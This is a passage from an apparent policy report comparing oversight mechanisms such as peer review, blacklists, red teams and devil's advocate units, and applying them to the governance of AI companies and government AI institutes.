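Japan left a complaint about its inspections alone for nine years after a voluntary review mission in 2007, but largely dealt with it within four years of another in 2016. Only the second mission had a follow-up, but the larger difference was the Fukushima accident in 2011. After it, the new regulator needed to win public trust, operators wanted to restart their reactors, and politicians could no longer treat inspection as a technical matter. A review seems to work best when the host already has a reason to change, which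 is a weakness in a device meant to counter complacency.

An outside review can also weaken a safeguard. Japanese law bars the nuclear regulator's staff from moving to ministries that promote nuclear power, to stop the old practice of rotating staff through the ministry. In 2012 the government planned to apply the rule only to senior officials, but parliament extended it to all staff. In June 2026 the ruling party asked the prime minister to relax the rule, citing IAEA advice to let staff move more freely. The regulator's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, confirmed to parliament that the IAEA had recommended the change but said it raised concerns about independence and needed careful study. *Don't Undermine the Independence of Nuclear Regulation* (2026), an editorial in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper *Shimbun Akahata*, reports these events and opposes the change.

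The IAEA's reasoning may be sound. A small agency whose staff can never leave for related work will struggle to recruit, as other bodies with cooling-off rules have struggled. But the advice would reopen a route of capture that the 2007 team had overlooked, and critics were already uneasy when it arrived. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by an anti-nuclear group, questions whether the regulator is independent enough of operators. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, describes a rule change that gives one reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa until April 2031, instead of September 2029, to build a required safety facility. That decision was made openly, so it was not drift in itself, but a series of such decisions in the industry's favour would be worth reviewing.

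### Peer review among operators

American nuclear companies have reviewed each other since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. That December they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant, watching crews at work and in simulators.

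INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it tells each plant's chief executive, and at a yearly meeting the chief executives learn which plants have done well. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the companies, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. A bad grade therefore costs a company money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of his peers.

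Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains why competitors would agree to peer review. Another serious accident anywhere in the United States might close all their plants, so each company has a stake in the others' safety. National regulators who review each other have a weaker stake, because an accident abroad damages confidence in nuclear power but does little harm to their own agency.

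Rees also shows the limits of pressure from peers. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after operators were found asleep on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the owner's top executives soon left. The letter had force partly because the NRC was keeping an expensive plant idle. Peer review among companies may therefore need the backing of a regulator, and so may not be able to replace one.

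Confidentiality is the most disputed part of the arrangement. Its defenders argue that plant staff admit mistakes more freely if the admissions will not reach newspapers or courts. A federal appeals court accepted a related argument in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), when it let the NRC withhold INPO reports that the agency had received voluntarily. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from telling whether INPO itself has drifted from its mission, and it can keep useful knowledge from people who need it. The 2007 team in Japan found that the country's regulators had no access to the operating experience that INPO shared with Japanese companies.

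### Whether INPO made plants safer

American reactors did improve. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Output is only an indirect measure of safety, but the two are connected because a plant that breaks down less often also relies on its safety systems less often. Unplanned emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the same years.

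It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this, because every company joined at once and left no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and published its own grades through most of the 1980s and 1990s, while crews and engineers gained experience. Many electricity markets opened to competition in the late 1990s, which made every idle day more expensive. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, link deregulation and mergers to a 10 percent rise in reactors' operating performance, mainly through shorter shutdowns. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) found that safety did not suffer when plants passed to competitive owners, and by some measures improved.

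The closure of bad plants explains less of the improvement. About a dozen reactors shut permanently between 1989 and 1998. If ten reactors running at 40 percent of capacity had closed while another hundred ran at 68 percent, the average would have risen by only 2.5 points, but it rose by 22 points in the 1990s.

Output rose twice as much in INPO's second decade as in its first, which is some evidence against INPO as the main cause. But better training and management may take years to show results, and it would be surprising if regular expert visits with financial consequences had done nothing. INPO probably helped, but nobody knows how much. Neither its visits nor the NRC's inspections stopped the corrosion of the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

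A better test would compare plants that narrowly missed a higher grade with plants that narrowly earned one. Following plants after a bad grade would mislead, because a plant that has just had its worst year will usually do better the next year anyway. INPO has the data to compare plants near the cutoff, but the data are confidential and independent researchers cannot get them.

### A blacklist for money laundering

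Reviews of countries' defences against money laundering have more serious consequences than the IAEA's missions. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards for banks and governments. Officials from other countries visit each member, grade its laws and how well they work, and publish a report. If a country does not correct serious faults, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" for closer monitoring. The worst cases go on a blacklist, and members tell their banks to treat business with those countries as high-risk.

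The FATF published its first blacklist in 2000, naming 15 countries and territories. It eventually named 23, and by October 2006 it had removed them all after reforms. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) studied the later lists and found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing. The effect was strongest in countries that depended on foreign banks, which suggests that the banks supplied much of the pressure.

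Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimate that gray-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. A listing often coincides with other bad news, so that figure may include losses that would have happened anyway.

The reforms have improved laws more than practice. The FATF's own *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) says that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent of the countries it had assessed scored low or moderate on how well their banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. A government can pass a law in months to get off an FATF list, while training investigators takes years and is harder for visiting assessors to verify.

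The consequences are also uneven. FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade in both 2006 and 2016 for failing to identify the real owners of companies, but the FATF never listed it. North Korea, by contrast, has remained on the blacklist for years, because a government already cut off from foreign banks has little more to lose.

### What gives a review effect

| Review | Compulsory? | Published? | Cost of a bad result | What changed |
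|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA in Japan, 2007 | No | Yes | Almost none | Very little |
| IAEA in Japan, 2016 | No | Yes | Loss of trust while reactors were restarting | Inspectors gained new powers |
| INPO | In practice, through insurance | No | Higher premiums and embarrassment among peers | Plants ran better, for disputed reasons |
| FATF | In practice, through the lists | Yes | Costlier access to foreign banks | Laws improved more than results |

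Four cases are too few to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. They show that publication alone is not enough, since Japan's 2007 report was public, and that an unpublished review can still have some effect. The most promising feature is having consequences for ignoring the findings, because both INPO and the FATF impose them and changes followed in both cases.

Attaching consequences to a review's findings also gives the organisation under review a reason to hide its faults, as the veterans' board did when its reviewers' findings became its official score. INPO reduces this problem by watching crews directly instead of relying on managers' reports. Pairs of inspectors in the randomised trial in King County also worked by direct observation.

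INPO and the FATF put pressure on companies and governments that lose money from a bad result. A guardian body such as a regulator has no profits to lose, and cutting its budget would only make it weaker. The consequences therefore have to fall on the people in charge. For example, the head of the body could be required to answer each finding in public by a fixed date, or be barred from reappointment if serious findings remain open.

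Reviewers have a motive to go easy on each other because their own agencies are reviewed too, although nobody has shown that they do. A Frenchman led the 2007 team in Japan a year after the IAEA's first full mission reviewed his agency, and the American member's agency was reviewed in 2010. Reviewers also share their profession's idea of what is normal. INPO weakens the motive for leniency by also using permanent staff who have no plant of their own, but the plants' owners fund and govern INPO. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank lead some evaluations of countries' anti-money-laundering controls, while teams from fellow member countries carry out others. Researchers could test whether peers are more lenient by comparing the grades the two groups give, after adjusting for differences in the countries they evaluate.

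The custodian of an AI settlement would have few comparable bodies to review it, and its reviewers might soon need a favour from it. Its founders could instead draw reviewers from fields such as nuclear safety, aviation and bank supervision, supported by technical staff who have agreed that for some years they will not work for the custodian or the companies it oversees. These reviewers would know less about AI than the people they were judging, but they would be better placed to ask why the custodian had overruled its own inspectors.

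## Laboratory studies and case histories of internal challenge units

An internal challenge unit can question a guardian body's decisions every week, while an outside review team may visit once every few years. In experiments, organised disagreement usually improves a group's decisions, but agency managers have often ignored challenge units, even when the units were right.

### Experiments on organised disagreement

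Management researchers have mostly compared three methods. In the expert approach, a group receives a recommendation and the reasons for it. In devil's advocacy, the group also hears a critic attack the recommendation, without having to propose anything better. In dialectical inquiry, a rival team builds a second plan on opposite assumptions, and the group hears both. In a typical experiment, students read about a company's problem, use one of these methods and write a plan, which judges score.

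Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that two decades of this research show that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve on expert advice. Researchers disagreed about which works better, so Schwenk (1989) pooled the experiments in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*.

Experiments conflict on whether opposed teams or a devil's advocate works better. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that opposed teams produced better assumptions than groups with a devil's advocate. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found the reverse, though its devil's advocate groups also took longer. That study had only 25 groups. With about a dozen groups per method, an experiment can reliably detect only differences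 larger than one standard deviation, so small experiments can easily contradict each other.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested fast-rising middle managers over repeated trials. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better decisions than seeking consensus, so the benefit is not limited to students. The two methods also had a drawback in the 1986 experiment, where members of consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together.

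The critics in these experiments had been assigned their role. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared such critics with sincere ones. Both used the same scripted arguments, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), so only the group's beliefs about the speaker differed. Some groups thought the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenters had assigned the role. Of the groups that knew, some were aware that the speaker privately agreed with the argument, some that the speaker disagreed, and some did not know the speaker's view. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any form of assigned dissent.

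This is discouraging for challenge units, because even an advocate known to be sincere had less effect when the experimenters had assigned the role. In an earlier study by Nemeth's team, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view, which may explain the weaker effect. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth adds that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

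The experiments also leave out much of what makes challenge hard in an agency. In a student group, no one's promotion depends on the plan, and the advocate has read the same few pages as everyone else. Evidence from real organisations is less encouraging. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) combined 78 articles on disagreement among managers about strategy. It found that such disagreement tended to damage managers' relationships and use of information, and so their decisions. Poor results can also cause disagreement, so the damage may be smaller than it looks.

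### Israel's devil's advocates

After the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a small challenge unit that became known as Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes a staff of talented and respected officers whose memos went straight to the directorate's chief and to all major decision-makers. Nobody had to reply to the memos, and the unit could not block a decision.

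INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a history of the unit written with access to internal documents. The historians found that the unit worked best when the intelligence chief trusted its head. Friction with the analysts could shut it out of their discussions, and it was too small to keep up with their material. The historians judge the unit by whether it makes analysts compete to interpret the evidence, not by whether its own assessments prove right. This standard is fair to a unit whose job is to argue unlikely cases, but the unit could meet it even if leaders ignored every warning.

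In the three weeks before Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people, the head of the Israeli army's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes two written notes to decision-makers in the army and the government. He repeated the warning at an annual assessment session and in a debate before the head of military intelligence. The army did not change course. Two days before the attack, it moved two commando companies to the West Bank, according to IDA, an American defence research institute.

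This account comes from a letter that the unit's head wrote two months after the attack, when he had an obvious interest in having been right. The notes have dates and wide distribution lists, though, so the army could easily check the claim. A bigger limitation is that he predicted a confrontation, not an invasion, so leaders who believed the unit's warning might have prepared for rockets. The Jerusalem Post reports that army intelligence saw its main failure as the fact that nobody had taken the idea of a mass invasion seriously.

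Sincere dissenters fared no better. Lawfare describes a young non-commissioned officer who wrote three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians. In September 2026 the army dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary" (Swan, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*, 2026). The dismissed officer disputes the army's decision to blame him personally (Israel National News, *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed*, 2026). Sincere dissent may persuade a group of equals, as in Nemeth's experiment, but it did not make senior officers listen to junior ones.

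### Testing American airports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw American airport security before 2001, set up a unit called the Red Team in 1990, after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland. The unit tested defences rather than arguments, with four to eight agents who tried to get fake bombs past airport screeners. The FAA's local offices ran tests too, but they had to put the fake bomb in an uncluttered bag where a screener could easily see it. The Red Team hid it among other objects, as a terrorist would.

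In Frankfurt in 1996, the team planned to test the X-ray screening of checked bags 60 times. Screeners missed all of the first 13 fake bombs. The FAA paused the tests so that the airlines could improve, but a few months later screeners missed another 18. Screeners who could catch one bomb in ten would have had only about a 4 percent chance of missing 31 in a row.

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) found that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, but that screening had not improved lastingly. The team reported to the FAA's security headquarters, which sent letters to airlines and imposed some fines. But headquarters did not track whether anyone fixed the problems, and local offices typically did not receive the letters they needed for their own checks. The team heard little about what happened to its findings.

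The Red Team's realistic methods made its results more useful for finding weaknesses, but the FAA also considered those results unsuitable as evidence for fines, because the methods went beyond the standard tests that screening companies knew about. Fines had to be based on the easier tests that local offices ran.

Bogdan Dzakovic, a former team leader, went further in his testimony to the 9/11 Commission, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003). He said that the team had breached security up to 90 percent of the time and that the FAA had suppressed its warnings. The inspector general found no evidence of suppression. For example, Dzakovic suspected that managers had begun to give local offices notice of some tests to improve the results, but failure rates rose slightly afterwards. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles whistleblower disclosures, concluded that aviation security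 had suffered seriously whether the FAA had hidden the findings or merely neglected them.

In AviationPros' *Ex-Employee Says FAA Warned before 9/11*, Dzakovic says that team members also took their concerns to the inspector general, Congress's auditors and members of Congress, and that nobody acted. Acting on the team's findings might not have prevented the September 2001 attacks, since the rules then allowed passengers to carry short knives.

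After the attacks, the government disbanded the Red Team and created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to screen passengers. TSA kept all former team members out of its own covert testing unit, and its head said this was meant to avoid repeating the old mismanagement. The Office of Special Counsel objected that the inspector general had faulted the managers, not the team.

In 2015 ABC News reported leaked results showing that undercover investigators had got banned items past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The investigators were from the homeland security department's inspector general, which is outside TSA. The department reassigned TSA's acting head the same day, and it probably acted that quickly more because of the leak than because of the test itself.

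### Objecting to a shuttle launch

NASA gave its internal challengers more formal authority. In January 2003, foam from the fuel tank hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Managers would need its approval to waive a technical requirement.

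NASA set up a version of this authority under its chief engineer. At the review before a July 2006 launch, the chief engineer and the head of safety voted against flying because foam from another part of the tank might damage the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle could not return safely. The two officials did not appeal, and the flight ended safely.

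The safe landing is weak evidence that Griffin was right. Even if the risk of disaster had been one in ten, nine flights in ten would have ended safely. Unlike Columbia's managers in 2003, who could let the engineers' request drop without giving reasons, Griffin had to explain publicly why he was rejecting a named official's objection, and his explanation included a plan for rescuing the crew.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

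In 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a programme of mock commando attacks on power plants. The attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants, even though guards usually knew the date in advance. The NRC cancelled the programme in 1998 to save money. David Orrik, who ran the programme, filed a formal dissent, and newspapers reported the cancellation. The NRC restored the tests within months. In 2005 Congress required each plant to be tested at least once every three years.

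The attackers' independence remained in doubt. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attacking force, but Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants, so its attackers had a reason to go easy on its guards. NRC staff still designed and judged the exercises, which limited the problem but did not remove it. The NRC could make a plant strengthen its defences, so a poor result usually led to repairs, whereas the Red Team's findings usually did not.

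### Advocates for electricity customers

Since the early 1970s, 33 American states have created public advocates, who are paid to argue for customers when a commission decides what an electricity company may charge. A typical advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million in 2009. The office is outside the commission, and in most states the governor or attorney general appoints its head. NCEP's *Consumer Advocates Mini Guide* (2022) says that state budgets fund some advocates and charges to utilities fund others, and that five states have no advocate, public or private.

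Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) explain in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* why regulatory commissions listen to consumer advocates. An advocate can see everything the company files, call expert witnesses and appeal to the courts. The commission has to justify its decision from the evidence, so if it ignores the advocate's case, a court may overturn the decision. In 2006 Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility, asked for an 11 percent return on its shareholders' money. A consumer group's expert argued for much less. The commission allowed 10.045 percent, less than the 10.19 percent its own staff had recommended.

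Fremeth and colleagues analysed all 1,349 major rate reviews from 1980 to 2007. They estimate that an advocate reduces the allowed return by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 13.5 percent. For the average company in 2007, that reduction amounted to $7.9 million a year, or 3.7 percent of operating income. Companies in states with advocates were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in a given year, probably because they put off asking for higher prices.

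The lower return saves a household about $6 a year. Fremeth and colleagues found that advocates saved households more, $42, by persuading commissions to shift costs from households to businesses. Policy guides such as RMI's quote the $42 figure, but it depends on just three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007.

The estimate for returns has a similar weakness. It compares each state with itself over time, so it depends mainly on the 16 states that created advocates after 1980. Seven of them did so in 1981, which leaves at most two earlier years for comparison. As a check, Fremeth and colleagues used the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict whether a state had an advocate. This gave a larger effect of 0.83 points. They expect more pro-consumer states to have both offices, but those states may also choose stricter commissioners.

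Despite these doubts, this is the best measurement of what a funded challenger achieves in a real institution. It shows that advocates pull decisions toward the side they represent, but not that they make decisions more accurate, since a company that earns too little may neglect its power lines. A guardian body would therefore need to fund whichever side is otherwise unrepresented, such as people who live near a reactor.

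### When challenge gets an answer

| Challenger | Whom it reported to | Who had to answer it | Could it stop a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's devil's advocates | The head of military intelligence | Nobody | No |
| FAA Red Team | FAA security headquarters | Nobody, in practice | No |
| NASA's chief engineer | NASA's head | NASA's head | It could refuse waivers, but NASA's head could overrule it on a launch |
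| NRC mock attackers | The NRC | The plant's owner | No, but the NRC could order repairs |
| Electricity customers' advocates | Usually elected officials outside the commission | The commission, in its written decision | No, but a court could overturn the decision |

The two challengers that nobody had to answer had the least effect. Five cases are too few to prove that a duty to answer made the difference, and a leader can still answer an objection badly. But answering takes little effort and leaves a record, so an investigator can later compare the warning with the reasons for rejecting it.

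A veto gives the challenger more power, but it also makes the challenger a second decision-maker with its own reasons to be too cautious. A fixed rule can sometimes replace the argument. The Israeli army plans to base its readiness on what enemies are capable of doing instead of what analysts think they intend, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says*. Under that rule, nobody would have to convince a general that Hamas wanted a war, but the army would need a larger standing force in quiet years.

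### Why challenge units fade

A challenge unit needs the freedom to agree, because leaders get used to a unit that objects to everything. Suppose 5 of an agency's 100 yearly assessments are seriously wrong. If the unit objects to all 100, each objection has a 5 percent chance of being right, and leaders learn nothing from it. If the unit objects to only 10, including 4 of the 5 that are wrong, each objection has a 40 percent chance of being right.

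Giving a decision-maker too many alternatives can be as useless as giving none. Oren recalls in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* (2022) that after 1973, the new head of Israeli military intelligence responded to signs of a possible Syrian attack by giving the defence minister 18 options. Oren thinks he did this to protect himself from another charge of reckless optimism, but a list that long does not help a minister decide whether to mobilise.

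Units also lose good people and status. Kuperwasser described the Israeli unit as highly regarded in 2007. Bar's *7 October* (2024) reports that by October 2023 it had fewer officers, a lower-ranking commander and little relevance. Dzakovic complained that TSA had given him make-work in retaliation for his disclosures, which could discourage others from joining similar teams. The Jerusalem Post's *October Council* reports a warning that many Israeli soldiers still fear looking like a "nuisance" if they raise dangers with their commanders.

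A long quiet period makes a unit look unnecessary, and managers can then abolish it by declaring its task everyone's job. The United States created a national intelligence officer for warning in 1979. In 1992, after American intelligence had failed to warn of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a task force found that the officer had never had enough support. The post gained clear responsibility for warning only in 2006. Four years later the director of national intelligence abolished it, on the grounds that "every officer is a warning officer". Two former heads of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, replied that nobody is accountable for a task assigned to everyone. According to IDA, a similar post now exists under another name, with few staff.

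The customers' advocates have lasted better. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate's office, and several states had strengthened theirs. These offices are established by statute, outside the body they challenge, and every request for higher prices gives them new work. Katz and Schneider (2023) report that they must now also follow working groups, task forces and legislative hearings, so they risk being overstretched.

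Under a similar model, the founding agreement for an AI settlement's custodian could give a challenge team access to all inspection files and require the custodian's head to answer the team's objections in writing before clearing a disputed system. The parties to the settlement, rather than the custodian's head, could choose the team's leader. The parties could also have the team plant hidden violations for the custodian's inspectors to find, to keep the team in practice during quiet years.

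## What the rules of existing and proposed AI guardian bodies show

Companies and governments have set up several bodies to guard against harm from advanced AI. Most are a few years old, so they have almost no results to measure, but their founding rules show which devices the founders chose. A few early disputes have tested those devices.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may therefore give up profit for the public's sake, but the public cannot make them do so. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this structure also leaves the company wide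 leeway in judging its own benefit to society. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that the mission "needs machinery".

The main device is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-seat body that Anthropic announced in 2023. In its founding statement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. The trust holds a special class of stock with no economic value, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. It was to start by electing one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026 it had the right to fill four of seven board seats.

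The trust has little direct power over what the company does. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's stock carries no vote on general shareholder matters. The filing also gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). A trustee who thinks a new model is too dangerous to release can advise against it, but to stop the release, the trust would have to rely on the directors it elected or replace them with others who would act.

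Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The founding statement provides only for trustees to receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. Any veto must therefore come from the trust's directors or from terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

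Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. When it announced a later appointment, Anthropic explained that existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company. Each term lasts one year. If a simple majority decides, any three trustees can decline to re-elect the other two within a year, so a lone dissenter has little security. The short terms do not expose the trust to outsiders as they would a public commission, because no politician or investor fills the seats.

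Turnover has been fast. Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026.

Anthropic's trustees may not directly own its stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That removes one financial motive for leniency, but trustees may still hope for a job at the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is no sign that he had favoured the company as a trustee, but a rule like the one for senior bank examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation would have made him wait a year before taking the job.

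The trust's majority on the board depends on keeping its seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. The chief executive could break most ties. If the two groups had disagreed, the vacancy would usually have given the final decision to him rather than to the trust's directors, who oversee him.

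### Who can overrule the trust

The founders of the trust wanted to be able to fix it if the design turned out badly, so in 2023 they provided that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained power. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public, so outsiders could not check how many votes it would take to dismantle the trust.

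Since the share sale in November 2026, a company owned by the seven co-founders has held a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Employees received a class of stock that votes only on certain protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

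On that reading, the managers the safeguard is meant to restrain can remove it if their staff agree. Needing that agreement gives some protection, because employees who joined for the mission could refuse. Public shareholders, who have the most obvious interest in profit, could not remove it alone.

The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their joint company, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share lapses, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its membership supports that description. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre on keeping AI aligned with human aims, but the four serving in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve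 and a physicist. They may be better at resisting pressure than at judging whether a technical safeguard works.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's experience shows that a legal power of dismissal may have little effect in practice. On 17 November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later Altman was on his way back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

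An independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Whether or not the board was right, the episode shows a wide gap between legal and actual independence. The directors had the authority to act, but the staff could all leave for a competitor, and the company would have been worth very little without them. Anthropic's trust would face the same threat if its directors dismissed a popular chief executive.

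In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. It also received about 26 percent of the shares, whereas Anthropic's trust has no such stake. The shares give the foundation an income that no legislature controls, but its wealth now depends on the value of the company it oversees.

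The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can hold back the release of a model, a more direct power than any that Anthropic has described for its trust. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time of the restructuring. Seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, then also sat on the company's board, so if they had voted to remove the company's directors, they would largely have been removing themselves. Delaware's attorney general, whose approval OpenAI needed, required the foundation to have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board within a year, including the committee's chair.

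| Device | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation and committee |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | No separate income in the founding statement | Shares in the company |
| Terms | One year, renewable | No fixed term announced |
| Removal | Fellow trustees can decline to re-elect | Fellow directors |
| Cooling-off | A trustee joined the company's management in 2026 | None announced |
| Outside review | None in the founding statement | State attorneys general |
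| Expiry | None, though others can change the trust | None |
| Internal challenge | Trustees advise and choose directors | The committee can hold back a release |
| Publication | Trust agreement not public before the October filing | Deliberations not public |

### Institutes inside governments

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and the United States announced a similar body that month. Neither had its own statute at the start. The British institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and the American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. Both relied on companies voluntarily letting them test models.

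Ministers soon changed both. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on competitiveness and less on regulation. These were open decisions rather than mission drift, but they show how easily a government can redirect a body that exists only by ministerial choice. An announcement was enough here, whereas the US Congress had to pass a law to shrink the consumer finance bureau's funding.

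The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers because the EU's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that break its rules on general-purpose models. The Act provided for those fines from August 2026. But the office is a department of the Commission with no board or budget of its own, and some of its units enforce the Act while others support European AI research and innovation. Japan's nuclear regulator likewise sat in a ministry that both promoted and regulated nuclear power before the Fukushima accident, and the US offshore oil regulator combined similar aims before the Deepwater Horizon spill.

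A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office. Members serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of AI companies and declare their interests. The panel can send the office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate, but the Act does not oblige it to. The panel is therefore closer to Israel's devil's advocates than to the electricity customers' advocates, whose arguments a regulator must answer in its written decision.

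| Device | UK institute | US counterpart | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Department's budget | Yearly vote by Congress | EU budget, through the Commission |
| Head's term | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Removal | The department | The Commerce Department | The Commission |
| Cooling-off | Civil service rules, for up to two years | Federal rules, with a one-year contact ban for senior staff | Staff must report new jobs for two years, and senior officials may not lobby former colleagues for one |
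| Outside review | National Audit Office and Parliament | GAO and the department's inspector general | European Court of Auditors, and a Commission evaluation due by August 2028 |
| Expiry | None, but ministers could close it | None, but it began without a statute | None |
| Internal challenge | No separate unit at its founding | No separate unit at its founding | Alerts from the scientific panel |
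| Publication | Research and some test results | Guidance and some test results | Guidance, and panel members' interests |

Most of the entries for the government bodies are general rules for public servants, not designed with AI in mind. The clearest exception is the EU's evaluation, which must cover whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. However, the Commission, which is the office's parent body, will carry out the evaluation.

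### Two early tests and new state laws

Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause work on a model if its safeguards fell behind the dangers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The usual defence of such a change is that a careful company that stops alone only lets less careful ones take the lead. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but thinks any slowdown has to involve the whole industry.

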